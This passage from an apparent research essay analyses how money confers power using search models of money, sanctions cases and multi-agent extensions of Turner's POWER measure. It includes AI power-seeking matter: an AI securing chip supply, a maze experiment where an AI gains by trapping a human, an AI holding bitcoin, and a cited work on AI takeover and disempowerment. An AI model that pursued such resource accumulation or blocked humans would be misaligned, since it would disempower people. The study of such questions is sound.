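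An agent can hold some of its money and spend the rest. According to Obata (小畑), Hicks ranked assets by their liquidity in 1935 and in the 1960s studied liquidity as a choice among alternative assets. From 1969 onwards, he saw liquid holdings as a complement to a person's other assets. On this view, holding money can help an agent make commitments as well as postpone them. For example, a farmer who keeps some cash can more safely put the rest of their wealth into land and a barn, because a bad harvest won't force them to sell.

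An agent whose best chance is a gamble may be wrong to keep any reserve. Levinstein and Rushing allow that it can be rational to follow a fragile plan with a small chance of extreme success. If a rare seed has a one-in-ten chance of producing a crop worth 20, the farmer should spend the coin on it now, since the seed is worth 2 on average.

Levinstein and Rushing conclude that capable agents will tend to converge on plans that can withstand surprises, and not necessarily on money or influence. They argue from examples and don't prove a theorem, but the farmer's choices fit their view, since the best response changes with the available goods, the timing of news and the reliability of the coin. In one of their examples, an AI system that wants to calculate the digits of π needs computer chips for as long as it runs. They suggest that, instead of seizing the factories that make chips, it may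 prefer to ensure that there is an economy able to produce them, improve their design and recover from disasters.

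## Why money works only while others accept it

A farmer who keeps a coin so they can choose a crop later needs the merchant to accept it then. The farmer's calculation included a single probability that the merchant would, and the shop model sets that probability to 1. Neither explains why a seller would give up something useful for a token or a ledger entry.

### Other people in the transition function

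In the shop's MDP, the shopkeeper is part of the transition function, not a second agent. The single transition from paying to having the bread represents several choices the shopkeeper must make: to open the shop, take the coin, hand over the bread and let the customer leave with it.

POWER therefore depends on how other people behave. The full expression is POWER(s, γ | σ), where σ is the set of rules they follow. The same eight coins give a POWER of 0.9 in a town where sellers accept them and 0.5 in one where sellers refuse them. Turner and colleagues' theorems compare states within one environment and hold for any σ, so they give no reason to expect one σ rather than another.

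A modeller could include in the state whether sellers accept coins, so that "eight coins, accepted" and "eight coins, refused" become different states that the modeller can compare using the theorems. The modeller would still have to specify how likely sellers are to change their minds and whether the agent can influence them.

To see how much acceptance matters, let q be the probability that the shopkeeper accepts this customer's coins, and let a customer who meets a refusal still take the free water. With probability q, the customer gets the best of b + 1 goods, which averages (b + 1)/(b + 2). Otherwise the customer gets the water, which averages 1/2. Weighting the two cases and simplifying gives

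POWER(b coins, q) = 1/2 + q × b/(2(b + 2))

With eight coins and q at 0.25, POWER is 0.60. A single coin that sellers always accept gives 0.67. If q is 0, every balance gives 1/2. As the balance grows, POWER approaches 1/2 + q/2 but never exceeds it. So if q is below 1/3, no balance gives as much POWER as one coin that sellers always accept.

The formula also implies that a rich agent should care more about raising q than about getting another coin. With q at 0.25, a ninth coin adds about 0.002 to the POWER of an agent that has eight, while raising q by one percentage point adds 0.004.

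Proposition 6.6 cannot rank the customer with eight unreliable coins against the customer with one reliable coin. The reliable coin can buy either water or bread with certainty. With the unreliable coins, only water is certain, because any attempt to buy something else has a 75% chance of ending with water. No relabelling of the goods turns two certain outcomes into one, so the eight coins' options do not include a copy of the reliable coin's options. The reverse also fails, because the reliable coin offers no gambles. The averages differ, but the proposition does not establish a majority in favor of either customer.

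A customer refused by one shop may be able to try another. If four shops sell the same goods and each independently accepts coins with probability 0.25, at least one accepts with probability 0.68, and eight coins give POWER 0.77. If all four refuse for the same reason, such as a court order against this customer, the other shops are no help and POWER stays at 0.60. An agent that wants its money to be reliable therefore needs many sellers whose reasons for refusing are unrelated.

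### Why anyone accepts a coin

The standard theory of acceptance begins with Kiyotaki and Wright (1989), *On Money as a Medium of Exchange*. In their model, people specialise in producing one good and consuming another, meet in pairs at random, and trade only if each gives the other something on the spot. Which goods circulate as money depends on both their physical properties and what people believe about them. Fiat money, an object with no use of its own, can also circulate. Kiyotaki and Wright (1993), *A Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics*, give a simpler version that economists can solve by hand.

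Money solves the "double coincidence of wants" problem. The University of Helsinki's *Monetary theory* (2015), a set of lecture slides on the 1993 model, illustrates it with 100 different goods. If two people meet at random, the probability that each wants what the other makes is about 1 in 10,000. If one of them can pay with money, only that person has to want what the other makes, and the probability is about 1 in 100.

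In the slides' version of the model, everyone meets one other person each period, and x is the probability that this person makes something you want. A good gives a person who wants it a benefit of u, which is greater than the producer's loss of 1 from making it. Goods perish at once, so only money can carry value forward. A share m of people start with one coin each. Nobody can hold more than one coin or produce while holding one. Strangers know nothing about each other's past. Everyone multiplies value that arrives one period later by the discount factor γ = 1/(1 + r).

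Let V₁ be the attainable utility of a person with a coin and V₀ that of a person without one. Both depend on q, the probability that other people accept coins from someone who wants their goods. They satisfy

rV₁ = (1 − m) × x × q × (u + V₀ − V₁)

rV₀ = (1 − m) × x² × (u − 1) + m × x × a × (V₁ − V₀ − 1)

The first equation gives a coin holder's expected gain per period. To trade, the holder has to meet someone without a coin who makes the right good and accepts payment. The holder then consumes the good and no longer has a coin. In the second equation, the term with x² is the gain from barter. The other term is the gain from producing a good in exchange for a coin, which a person without one does with probability a. Since producing a good reduces the producer's payoff by 1, accepting a coin is worthwhile only if V₁ − V₀ is at least 1.

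At the point of indifference, V₁ − V₀ equals 1. Putting this into both equations and subtracting one from the other gives the threshold

q* = x + r/((1 − m) × x × (u − 1))

If q is above q*, everyone should accept coins, and if it is below, nobody should. The x in the formula is the chance that a barter partner wants what you make. Money has to be easier to pass on than your own product, by a margin that compensates you for producing now and consuming later. Rupert, Schindler and colleagues, including Wright, derive the same threshold for any production cost in their primer *The Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics*, and the margin disappears when production is free.

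Take x at 0.1, half of the people with coins, u at 3 and r at 0.01. The threshold is then 0.2, and the model has three equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which everyone's choice is best given everyone else's:

| Share of sellers who accept coins | Value with a coin | Value without one | What a seller should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 (after throwing the coin away) | 2 | Refuse |
| One in five | 2 | 1 | Either |
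| All | 6.4 | 4.6 | Accept |

If nobody else accepts coins, a seller who takes one has worked for something useless, so everyone refuses them, which confirms the belief that they are worthless. If everybody else accepts coins, having one is worth 1.7 more than not having one. This exceeds the effort of earning it, so sellers accept coins. The people, goods and tastes are the same in both cases. Even people without a coin are better off where money circulates, because they can earn one.

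The equilibrium in which one seller in five accepts coins is precarious. If slightly more sellers accepted them, everyone should, and if slightly fewer did, nobody should. It's also worse on average than pure barter, because half the people hold coins, which most sellers refuse, and these people cannot produce anything to barter with until they spend them. In *A Dynamic Analysis of Nash Equilibria in Search Models with Fiat Money*, Bonetto and Iacopetta (2018) study how an economy can move from partial to full acceptance over time. They use numerical experiments to identify conditions that favour the transition and to trace the effects of inflation on production and trade.

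Raising r from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.6, and with r at 0.1 the threshold exceeds 1. People that impatient should refuse coins even if everyone else accepts them, because they would wait too long to find something to buy. If nine people in ten hold coins, the threshold is 0.6 even with r at 0.01, since few people are left to produce anything.

An individual in this model takes q as given, but a large enough participant can change it. Suppose a government runs a quarter of all stalls and always accepts coins at them. Then q is at least 0.25, which is above the threshold of 0.2, so every private seller should accept coins as well. The equilibrium in which nobody accepts them no longer exists. An agent that sells something many people need could support a currency in the same way, and this power over money would not come from having a large balance.

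### How fragile is acceptance?

On the account so far, people could stop accepting money at any moment simply because they expected others to stop. Araujo and Guimarães (2011), in *Equilibrium selection in a fundamental model of money*, doubt that the equilibrium without money deserves equal weight, because it requires everyone to be sure that nobody will ever accept money under any circumstances. They drop this assumption and add a state of the world that drifts at random. Money becomes useful in itself at one distant extreme and too costly to use at the other. The chance of ever reaching either extreme can be as small as one likes.

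This slight change leaves only one equilibrium. People would certainly accept money where it is useful in itself. Someone just short of that region expects to enter it soon and so accepts money too, which gives people slightly further away a reason to do the same. A similar chain, leading people to refuse money, starts from the other extreme. Which chain prevails depends on how long someone who takes a coin at the boundary between acceptance and refusal would expect to wait before others accept it.

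In their version, trade is easier because people can go directly to the market for the good they want. With half the people holding coins, a production cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, money can circulate in the original model if γ is at least 0.5. If the drift is symmetric and its steps vary continuously, the new condition becomes 1 − √(1 − γ) > 1/2, so people always accept money if γ is above 0.75 and never do if it is below. The two conditions coincide as γ approaches 1, so patient people who can gain from trade settle on money.

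This is more reassuring about currencies in general than about a currency in trouble. The result for patient people assumes that conditions are equally likely to drift either way. If people expect conditions to get worse, a coin that sellers refuse today may never become acceptable again, and patience is no longer enough. The argument also assumes that everyone follows the chain of reasoning and trusts others to follow it.

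An object's physical properties also limit whether it can serve as money. According to *Acceptability, Means of Payment, and Media of Exchange* (1992), social conventions matter more than these properties, but an object that is especially costly to hold will not become money. In a model by Rupert and colleagues, each unit of money yields a benefit or imposes a storage cost while its owner holds it. Money can circulate despite a modest storage cost, but nobody spends it if the benefit of holding it is large enough.

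### Money as a record

*The Technological Role of Fiat Money* (Kocherlakota, 1998) uses a story about three people to explain what a seller receives when paid with a coin that has no use of its own. John has apples and wants bananas. Paul wants apples but has no bananas, so he pays John with money, and John uses it to buy bananas from George. One can describe the same events as gifts. John gives Paul apples, and George later gives John bananas because the money is evidence that John has done his part.

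George could do without the money if he already knew what John had given. Kocherlakota takes an economy with money, removes the money, and gives everyone a complete history of all transactions. People can then keep an imaginary balance for each person, which rises when that person gives something and falls when they receive something, and respond to it exactly as they would have responded to coins. *Money is Memory* (1996), the more technical version of the argument, proves that people can use such a record to achieve any allocation of goods they can achieve with money, even though nobody can commit to future behaviour in either case. The record may also allow allocations that money does not, so money is a primitive form of memory.

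The Helsinki slides add a public record to the search model, and everyone then produces for anyone who wants their good. People cut off anyone who refuses, along with anyone who trades with that person. With the earlier numbers, this arrangement is worth 20 to each person, compared with an average of 5.5 with money and 2 with barter. A coin records very little, because someone who has supplied ten strangers may hold the same single coin as someone who has supplied one.

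A fuller record isn't always better. Kocherlakota notes that a health insurer who could see all of a customer's medical purchases might infer a genetic risk and refuse to insure them, which the insurer couldn't infer from the customer's coins. His result also concerns what people could achieve with a perfect record, which no society of strangers keeps.

Kocherlakota's argument implies that a balance gives its holder power because other people treat it as evidence of what they owe the holder. An agent with no money but a well-documented history of useful work could have the same options as a rich one, if sellers honoured that history. A thief can spend stolen coins because coins don't record how their holder got them. But when a record names its holder, other people can refuse that person's money while accepting everyone else's.

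### Permission and its enforcers

Cohen (2001), a Marxist philosopher, argues in *Freedom and money* that people who lack money also lack freedom. He was disagreeing with Isaiah Berlin, who held that poverty deprives people of the means to use their freedom but not of freedom itself. Cohen's argument works even if freedom means only that nobody interferes. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Cohen on the money* (2006), he observes that other people will prevent you from getting most things unless you offer money for them, and writes that "to lack money is to be liable to interference".

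Jacobin's *A Lack of Money Means a Lack of Freedom* (2023) illustrates this with an American who wants to visit a sister in Glasgow. If the traveller has a ticket but is on the government's no-fly list, officials stop them at the airport. On Cohen's view, a traveller without a ticket faces the same kind of obstacle, because staff will keep them off the plane by force if necessary. A ticket, or the money to buy one, removes that interference.

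In the shop model, a customer with one coin has no action that leads to the cake, even if the cake is on the counter within reach. The model leaves implicit that the shopkeeper and the police enforce the rule against taking it without permission. The transition function looks the same whether a good is out of reach because of the laws of physics or because someone is guarding it, but the difference matters to an agent able to take what it wants.

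Cohen holds that stopping someone from taking another person's property restricts their freedom, even though they had no right to take it. A common objection is that without such a right, they lose no freedom. Cohen replies that this builds a judgment about rights into the meaning of freedom, and implies that a murderer in a justly run prison would still be free. His reply seems right for a theory of power, since the guard limits what the customer can do whether or not the guard is justified.

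Cohen's account also fits haircuts and nursing less well than seats on a plane that is about to leave, because haircuts and nursing don't exist until someone does the work. A baker who declines to bake for a penniless customer is declining to work for them, not preventing them from eating bread that is already there. Producers in the search model make every good on the spot, so money persuades them to act instead of persuading a guard to stand aside. Both uses of money depend on other people, but an agent that overcame the guards would gain only what already exists.

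In *Power* (1987), the political theorist Peter Morriss warns against confusing a power with the thing that provides it, a mistake he calls the vehicle fallacy. He builds on the philosopher Anthony Kenny's example that whisky can make people drunk because it contains alcohol, but the alcohol is not itself the capacity to intoxicate. Similarly, a money balance can give an agent power, but "money is power" is false if it equates the two.

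Morriss also distinguishes ability from what he calls ableness. A poor person has the ability to eat caviar, because their teeth and stomach work, but is not able to eat it in their actual circumstances, because they cannot pay for it. An agent with eight coins is in a similar position when the seller refuses them. It could buy any of nine goods if the seller were willing, but it can have only the water. POWER measures ableness, because the transition function describes the agent's actual circumstances.

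Bank balances are easier to observe than capacities, and observers can use them to rank agents by power if q is the same for everyone, because the order then matches the ranking by POWER. This method fails when q differs between agents, as with the eight unreliable coins and the single reliable one.

### Power over the people one pays

Political philosophers often use "power" to mean power over other people. Lovett (2025) argues in *Wealth, Power, and Equality* that wealth is power in this sense too, because a rich person can pay others to do what they want. Elon Musk, for example, could pay you to be his bodyguard for a day. Lovett argues that this holds whether power over someone is the ability to affect their behaviour or the ability to affect their well-being. Money motivates people because it helps most of them achieve many of their goals.

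Lovett's argument relies on acceptance twice. Musk can hire a bodyguard only if the bodyguard accepts his money, and the bodyguard accepts it because shops and landlords will accept it afterwards. If shops and landlords stopped accepting it, Musk would lose his influence over the bodyguard even though he had as many dollars as before. Lovett defines wealth as the control someone actually has over resources, which would exclude money its owner can't spend. The link between wealth and power then holds, but partly because of how Lovett defines wealth.

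Lovett argues that someone can have power over you by offering a benefit, even if they can't make you worse off. Critics might object that an offer of money gives no such power because it only improves a person's options. In Lovett's example, a doctor has the only cure for your fatal illness and will provide it if you become his servant. Withholding the cure leaves you no worse off than if the doctor had never existed, yet he seems to have power over you. The example is convincing, but it depends on there being only one doctor. An employer has much less power over a worker who has ten similar job offers.

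Lovett argues, about elected politicians, that people have less power over others if they have to give up a lot to use it. This applies to money too, because a rich person who influences others by paying them can only keep doing so by spending down their balance or earning more. The cost is negligible for a billionaire who wants one assistant, but may not be for someone who wants a whole town to obey them.

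A bank that can block a customer's payments also has power over that customer by Lovett's criteria, because it can affect the customer's behaviour and well-being, even if the customer is much richer than anyone who works there.

### Balances that stopped working

In February 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union, the United States and their allies barred transactions with Russia's central bank. The bank had about $640 billion in reserves, roughly $300 billion of it in the countries that joined the ban. Russia still legally owned this money, and the account balances did not fall. But Euroclear, the Belgian company that held the largest share, would no longer carry out Russia's instructions.

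Sellers around the world were still willing to accept euros, but a payment from an account passes through a chain of institutions, and all of them have to cooperate. If there are three, and each independently cooperates with probability 0.9, the probability q that they all cooperate is about 0.73. If one of them never cooperates, q is 0.

In December 2025, the EU indefinitely prohibited the return of about €210 billion of these reserves, so that its members no longer had to renew the measure every six months. That month, its leaders also agreed to fund a €90 billion loan to Ukraine by borrowing on the markets rather than drawing directly on the reserves, though they left open using the reserves later.

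Russia could still pay for things after the freeze. It kept its gold at home, held reserves in Chinese currency, and went on earning money from oil and gas. Under the shop model, these remaining funds should matter a great deal. An agent with eight coins drops from 0.90 to 0.83 if it loses the use of four, and to 0.50 if it loses the use of all eight. The comparison is only rough, since a state's goals are nothing like random rewards for single goods.

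Stablecoin issuers can block a holder without a bank's help, because the program that records who owns the tokens lets the issuer stop an address from sending them. In August 2022, the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide where they came from. Circle, the company that issues USDC, then froze about $75,000 of its tokens at the sanctioned addresses. Whoever controlled those addresses kept any keys they had and could still see the balance, but could not send the tokens. Tether, another issuer, did not immediately follow, saying that law enforcement had not asked it to. The same holder therefore faced different risks with two tokens each worth a dollar, because different companies issued them.

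Both cases fit the formula if q can differ between people. The search model has a single q because its people are anonymous. Accounts and blockchain addresses are not anonymous in this way, so a currency can have a q near 1 for most people and 0 for a few. Freezing some holders' money doesn't start the collapse that the search model describes, as long as other holders don't expect theirs to be frozen next.

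The reverse happened in Iraq, where people went on accepting a currency after its issuer had abandoned it. Before the Gulf War, Iraq used good-quality banknotes from a British printer. Iraqis later called them Swiss dinars because the printing plates supposedly came from Switzerland. After sanctions cut off the supply, Saddam Hussein's government began to print inferior notes of its own. In 1993, it cancelled the old 25-dinar notes and gave people a short time to exchange them. People in the Kurdish north, which the government no longer controlled, could not exchange theirs. They went on using the old notes among themselves for another ten years, though no central bank backed them.

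A Swiss dinar was worth one of Saddam's dinars in 1993 and well over a hundred by 2003. When the occupation authorities introduced a new currency that autumn, they gave 150 new dinars for each Swiss dinar and one for each Saddam dinar.

Kiyotaki and Wright's theory explains how this was possible. A note is useful only if other people will take it, and people in the north had every reason to expect that their neighbours would. The same note was useless in Baghdad, where people expected the opposite. But the theory does not explain all of the increase in value. What a note buys also depends on how many notes there are, and nobody could print more Swiss dinars, while the government in Baghdad printed its own notes freely. Mervyn King, then Governor of the Bank of England, argued in a 2004 lecture that the value of the Swiss dinar reflected beliefs about Iraq's political future. These included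 the chance that a later government would honour the notes, which had no issuer at the time.

### Whose cooperation each resource needs

An agent might accumulate resources other than money to keep its options open. The table compares several resources, assuming an ordinary legal system. The holder of each one also needs other people not to take it by force.

| Resource | To hold it | To transfer it | To use it |
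|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Nobody else | The recipient, usually in person | Sellers who accept it |
| Bank deposit | The bank, and authorities that could order a freeze | Both banks and the payment system between them | Sellers who accept payment from an account |
| Stablecoin | The issuer, which can block the address and has to keep assets behind the token | The issuer and the operators of the blockchain | Sellers who accept the token, or the issuer to redeem it |
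| Bitcoin | Nobody else, if the key stays secret and safe | The miners who add payments to the blockchain | Sellers who accept it, or an exchange |
| Gold | Nobody else, or a vault company | Carriers, and a recipient who trusts its purity | Buyers, except where the holder wants the metal itself |
| Computing hardware | The owner of the site, if rented | A buyer, carriers and sometimes an export authority | Suppliers of electricity, repairs and often software |
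| Energy | The owner of the battery or fuel store, if rented | A grid operator or carrier | Nobody else, if the holder has a machine to run on it |

Bitcoin works without an issuer or a bank, so an agent that the law does not recognise as a person, such as an AI system, may find it easier to hold bitcoin than to open a bank account. But the agent can spend its bitcoin only if a seller accepts it.

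Hardware and energy differ from the rest because they can serve some goals directly. To include this in the shop model, let each customer bring chips instead of coins and have the further option of running them on a task of its own, with a random reward between 0 and 1 like that of any good. If the seller refuses the chips, a customer with at least one can still choose between the water and the task, which averages 2/3. The formula becomes

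POWER(b chips, q) = 2/3 + q × b/(3(b + 3))

With eight chips and q at 0.25, POWER is 0.73, compared with 0.60 for eight coins. When q is 0, it is still 0.67 if the electricity supplier cooperates. If the supplier doesn't cooperate and the seller also refuses the chips, POWER is 1/2 again.

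## Prices and rivalry: power among several agents

A shop customer with eight coins has a POWER of 0.90 because she can buy any one of nine goods. If every price rises fourfold, she can choose from only three, including the free water, because the good that used to cost two coins now costs eight. Her POWER falls to 0.75, although she still has all eight coins and the seller still accepts them.

When prices rise by a factor of P, b coins buy what b/P coins used to buy, rounded down to a whole coin. A fourfold rise lowers the power of a customer with one coin from 0.67 to 0.50, but that of a customer with eighty coins only from 0.99 to 0.95. The richer customer loses access to sixty goods but can still choose the best of twenty-one.

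If balances rise fourfold along with prices, the customer has 32 coins and can afford nine goods again, so nobody's POWER changes. A growing balance therefore shows a gain in power only if prices have grown more slowly.

### Large buyers

So far, no purchase has affected any price. This is reasonable for someone buying a loaf, but less so for someone buying most of the flour in town. Suppose that good i takes i sacks of flour to make. The miller charges a customer one coin for the first sack, two for the second, and so on, because each further sack has to come from farther away. Good 1 still costs one coin, but good 2 now costs three, good 3 costs six and good 4 costs ten.

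A customer with one coin has a POWER of 0.67, as before. With eight coins, POWER is 0.80 instead of 0.90, and with a hundred it is 0.93 instead of 0.99. The first coin is enough to buy one more good, but later goods take more coins to add. For example, a customer with just enough coins for good 13 needs another fourteen for good 14.

The difference is larger if the customer wants as much flour as possible. Ten customers in ten separate towns, with ten coins each, can buy four sacks each, or forty in all. One customer with a hundred coins in a single town can buy thirteen.

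Stock markets provide precise evidence of this effect. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019, with identifiers that let them follow each trader. Large investors usually split an order into many small ones, so they treated a trader's successive purchases of a stock as one large order, and did the same for sales. They then measured how far the price moved. The relationship has the form

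I = c × (Q/V)^δ

where Q is the size of the order, V is the stock's daily trading volume, and I is the price change as a fraction of the stock's daily volatility, which is the typical size of its movement in a day. Across 2,299 measurements, δ averaged 0.489, which is consistent with a square root once they allowed for a small bias in the method. The average of c was 0.842.

With these figures, buying a tenth of a day's volume raises the price by about 0.27 of a day's volatility, and buying four tenths raises it by about 0.53. The larger order raises the price twice as much, and if the price follows the same curve as the order is filled, the total extra cost is eight times as high. The law also applies to sales, so multiplying a large shareholder's shares by today's price overstates the money they could raise quickly.

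*The "double" square-root law* (2025) calls this one of the most robust empirical regularities of the last thirty years. It also finds that market orders seem to move prices the same way on average, whether or not they are part of a larger order. But the result concerns shares, whose number is fixed on a given day. A baker who receives a large order can bake more, and may even offer a discount, so a large buyer of bread doesn't necessarily pay more per loaf.

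### POWER in a game

A buyer who raises the price of flour reduces what everyone else's coins can buy. Turner and colleagues' definition of POWER includes only one agent with goals, so it cannot represent this effect. In a project that Turner supervised, Jacob Stavrianos extended a simplified version of the measure to games with several players.

The games are Bayesian, which means that players may be unsure of one another's goals. Each player i first receives a type tᵢ, which determines its reward function, from a joint probability distribution that everyone knows. The players then choose their actions simultaneously, and each receives a reward that depends on its own type and on everyone's actions. A strategy profile σ specifies how every player acts for each type it might have. Let fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) be the reward that player i can expect from action aᵢ when the others follow their part of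 σ. Then

POWER(i, σ) = E[max fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

where the maximum is over the player's own actions and the average is over its own types. The formula holds everyone else's behaviour fixed and gives the best that one player could do. There is no discount rate because the players act only once.

Suppose a baker sells a single loaf to the highest bidder, and two customers, Ana and Ben, can each have water for free. Each customer's rewards for bread and water are independent uniform random numbers, and leftover coins are worth nothing to them. A customer who prefers bread therefore bids all their coins, and one who prefers water doesn't bid. A coin toss settles ties.

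If Ana and Ben have one coin each, a customer who wants the loaf gets it with probability 3/4, because the other customer bids half the time and then wins half of the ties. Each has a POWER of 0.625. If Ana gets a second coin, she can always have the loaf, and her POWER rises to 0.667. Ben can have it only when Ana doesn't want it, and his POWER falls to 0.583. If Ben then gets a second coin, both have a POWER of 0.625 again, and the price of a contested loaf has doubled.

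### When total POWER is fixed

Stavrianos's theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards add up to the same number c for every combination of types and actions. For any strategy profile in such a game,

Σ POWER(i, σ) ≥ c

The two sides are equal exactly when σ is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that every player's strategy is a best response to the others' for each of its possible types. This is because the most each player could get is at least what it gets under σ, and the two amounts are equal only if the player is already responding optimally. The players' actual payoffs always add up to c.

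In a simple game of this kind, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a prize worth 1 if the coins match, and the second wins it if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player wins, but the second could win by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. If both choose at random with even odds, neither can win more than half the time, and the total is 1. Stavrianos makes the same point with chess, where each of two beginners could win by playing optimally against the other.

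Stavrianos concludes that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get better at taking their opportunities. Beginners have more POWER in total, but that total includes opportunities they could not all take at once, so it doesn't mean they are better off.

The theorem does not transfer directly to money, because a constant number of coins doesn't imply a constant sum of rewards. As *zero sum is a misnomer* points out, payoffs in game theory must be utilities, and a transfer that is zero-sum in resources is often far from zero-sum in utility. In the original shop, moving a coin from a customer with eight to a customer with none lowers the first customer's POWER by 1/90 and raises the second's by 1/6.

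The constant-sum condition also limits how much players' goals can vary. If Ana's reward function could change while Ben's stayed the same, the sum of their rewards would change too. So each player's reward function must be the same for every type or, if the condition covers only combinations of types that can occur, must change with the others' to keep the sum constant. Ordinary shoppers' goals vary separately, and POWER was meant to average over this kind of variation.

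Part of the proof applies to any game. In equilibrium, every player gets the best it can, so the sum of POWER equals the total reward the players can expect. For Ana and Ben, this total is 1.25 however they divide the coins, because the loaf goes to someone who wants it whenever anyone does. A second loaf would raise the total to 1.33. The scarcity in Stavrianos's theorem comes from assuming that the total cannot grow.

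Games in which all players have identical rewards are the other extreme. Stavrianos suspects that the sum of POWER in these games equals the sum of what each player would have in the best case. This can't be true of every strategy profile, or even of every equilibrium. Two friends who both go to a dull café are in equilibrium even if both would prefer to meet at a better one, because neither gains by going to the better café alone. The equilibrium in which nobody accepts money has the same structure. *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, from a follow-up to Stavrianos's project, treats the two extremes as limiting cases and hypothesises a more general link between how well players' goals align and how scarce POWER is.

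### A human and an AI in a maze

Stavrianos's players act once, but agents that accumulate resources act repeatedly. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) measured a version of POWER for two agents that move around a grid over many steps. Agent H represents a human, and agent A represents an AI that learns much faster.

They first trained H to find the best policy for each of many random reward functions, while A moved at random. They then froze H's policies and trained A to respond optimally to each of them. A's POWER is the average value it attains against the frozen policies. H's POWER is the average value of its frozen policies once A has adapted to them. So H's POWER no longer measures attainable utility, because H might do better if it could learn again.

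One experiment, on a three-by-three grid, varied how similar two agents' goals were. With some probability, both agents received the same reward function, and otherwise they received independent ones. Across all pairs of positions, the correlation between the agents' POWER was 1 with identical goals and about −0.5 with independent goals, so in the independent case, positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. The correlation between the agents' rewards had to reach about 0.2 before the correlation between their POWER rose to zero.

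They then used a maze of 31 cells and kept the goals independent. In some runs, the agents could occupy the same cell. In others they could not, so one agent could block the other's way. The correlations in POWER were:

| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (farsighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, blocking brought their interests slightly closer together. Both had less POWER when they stood next to each other, so both did better by keeping apart. Blocking had the opposite effect for farsighted agents, because A had the most POWER where it could trap H in a dead-end corridor, and H had little there. The advantage of trapping H appeared fairly abruptly as the discount rate rose above about 0.9.

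Negative correlations arise even without blocking, when the agents can walk through each other, because the rewards belong to pairs of positions. When A moves, H faces a different set of rewards, even if H stays where it is. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and the agents could share cells, neither agent's position would affect the other's POWER, and the correlation would be zero.

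This matters for money because many customers care only about what they take home. They come into conflict when they want the same loaf, much as two agents do when they need the same corridor. The results in the table combine this kind of conflict with goals that directly concern the other agent's position, so the figures can't be applied to a market. Harris and simonsdsuo also say their conclusions are based on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation. They suggest testing other distributions of rewards, since real rewards are sparser than uniform random numbers.

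Like Stavrianos, they treat a reward function as an agent's goal. A later note on Turner's website about Stavrianos's write-up calls this a misconception about trained AI systems. Reward signals shape such a system during training but don't necessarily become its goal.

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what else must be true for AI systems' gain in power to disempower people, and bottlenecks are one candidate. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained an AI assistant to help one simulated user while a bystander pursued goals in the same grid. The assistant could move boxes that blocked people's paths. The researchers measured influence with a form of empowerment, meaning here how much information an agent's actions carry about what happens later.

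The bystander had less empowerment than under a reference policy in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. The assistant can do this without intending any harm. The bystander in the experiments never learned to respond to the assistant, so the experiments did not test what would happen if both sides adapted.

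### When one agent's wealth is another's loss

Power need not be scarce. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza to share. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested something else, the others would agree. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer. One person can then get their way only if the others can't prevent it.

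Suppose four friends are ordering one of four possible pizzas, with independent rewards uniform between 0 and 1. If everyone else would defer, each friend has a POWER of 0.8, and the total is 3.2. If one friend always decides and their tastes are unrelated, that friend has 0.8, the others have 0.5 each and the total is 2.3. But if the friends always share the same tastes, everyone has 0.8 even when only one decides, so POWER doesn't distinguish between being able to choose and being lucky in who chooses. The other three have no influence over the order, so Tarsney would not call them powerful.

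Money makes sellers behave a little like the deferential friends. A baker with plenty of bread will hand a loaf to anyone who pays, whatever the baker would have preferred to do with it. Payment doesn't make other customers defer, however, and how much they lose depends on whether the baker can produce more:

| Ana's and Ben's coins | POWER with one loaf | POWER with two loaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.625 and 0.625 | 0.667 and 0.667 |
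| 2 and 1 | 0.667 and 0.583 | 0.667 and 0.667 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.625 and 0.625 | 0.667 and 0.667 |

With two loaves, Ana's extra coin changes neither her POWER nor Ben's, but with one loaf, it raises hers by exactly as much as it lowers his. In the one-loaf case, a second coin gives either of them 1/24 more POWER whether or not the other has one, but if both get one, their POWER is the same as if neither had. So if earning the coin lowers each one's reward by a little less than 1/24, both have a reason to earn it before they know what they will want, and both end up worse off.

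Rivalry can therefore give an agent a new reason to earn money. In the original shop, a coin was useful only if it let the agent buy a new good, whereas Ana could already afford the loaf and needs the second coin only to outbid Ben. The number of goals for which earning that coin is useful still depends on the menu. For half of her possible goals, Ana prefers the water and has no use for the second coin.

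For most manufactured goods, the contest is likely to be temporary. A high price for bread encourages bakers to bake more, and after a while both customers can have a loaf. Money spent on a second oven could raise both Ana's and Ben's POWER. The contest lasts longer if all the bakers depend on something they can't quickly expand, such as the town's only mill.

Land is different because a higher price does not create more of it. If ten families want the only plot beside a lake, doubling all their savings still leaves nine of them without it. Builders can sometimes get round the limit by putting ten flats on the plot, but this works only if the families want flats, and it cannot satisfy a family that wants to live there alone.

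Status that comes from being ahead of others can't grow in this way either. Only one person can be the richest in town, and someone with that goal needs more coins than anyone else, however cheap everything else becomes. When two people both have this goal, the game between them is constant-sum, and Stavrianos's theorem applies without any assumption about prices.

Voting power also depends on a member's share of the votes. Giving every member of a hundred-member assembly a second vote changes nothing, but giving one member fifty more votes makes every other member's vote less likely to decide the result. Even if the law forbids buying votes, a rich candidate can spend money on advertising. Printers can supply more posters to both candidates, but they still compete for the same seat.

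## Paying or taking: when an agent still needs trading partners

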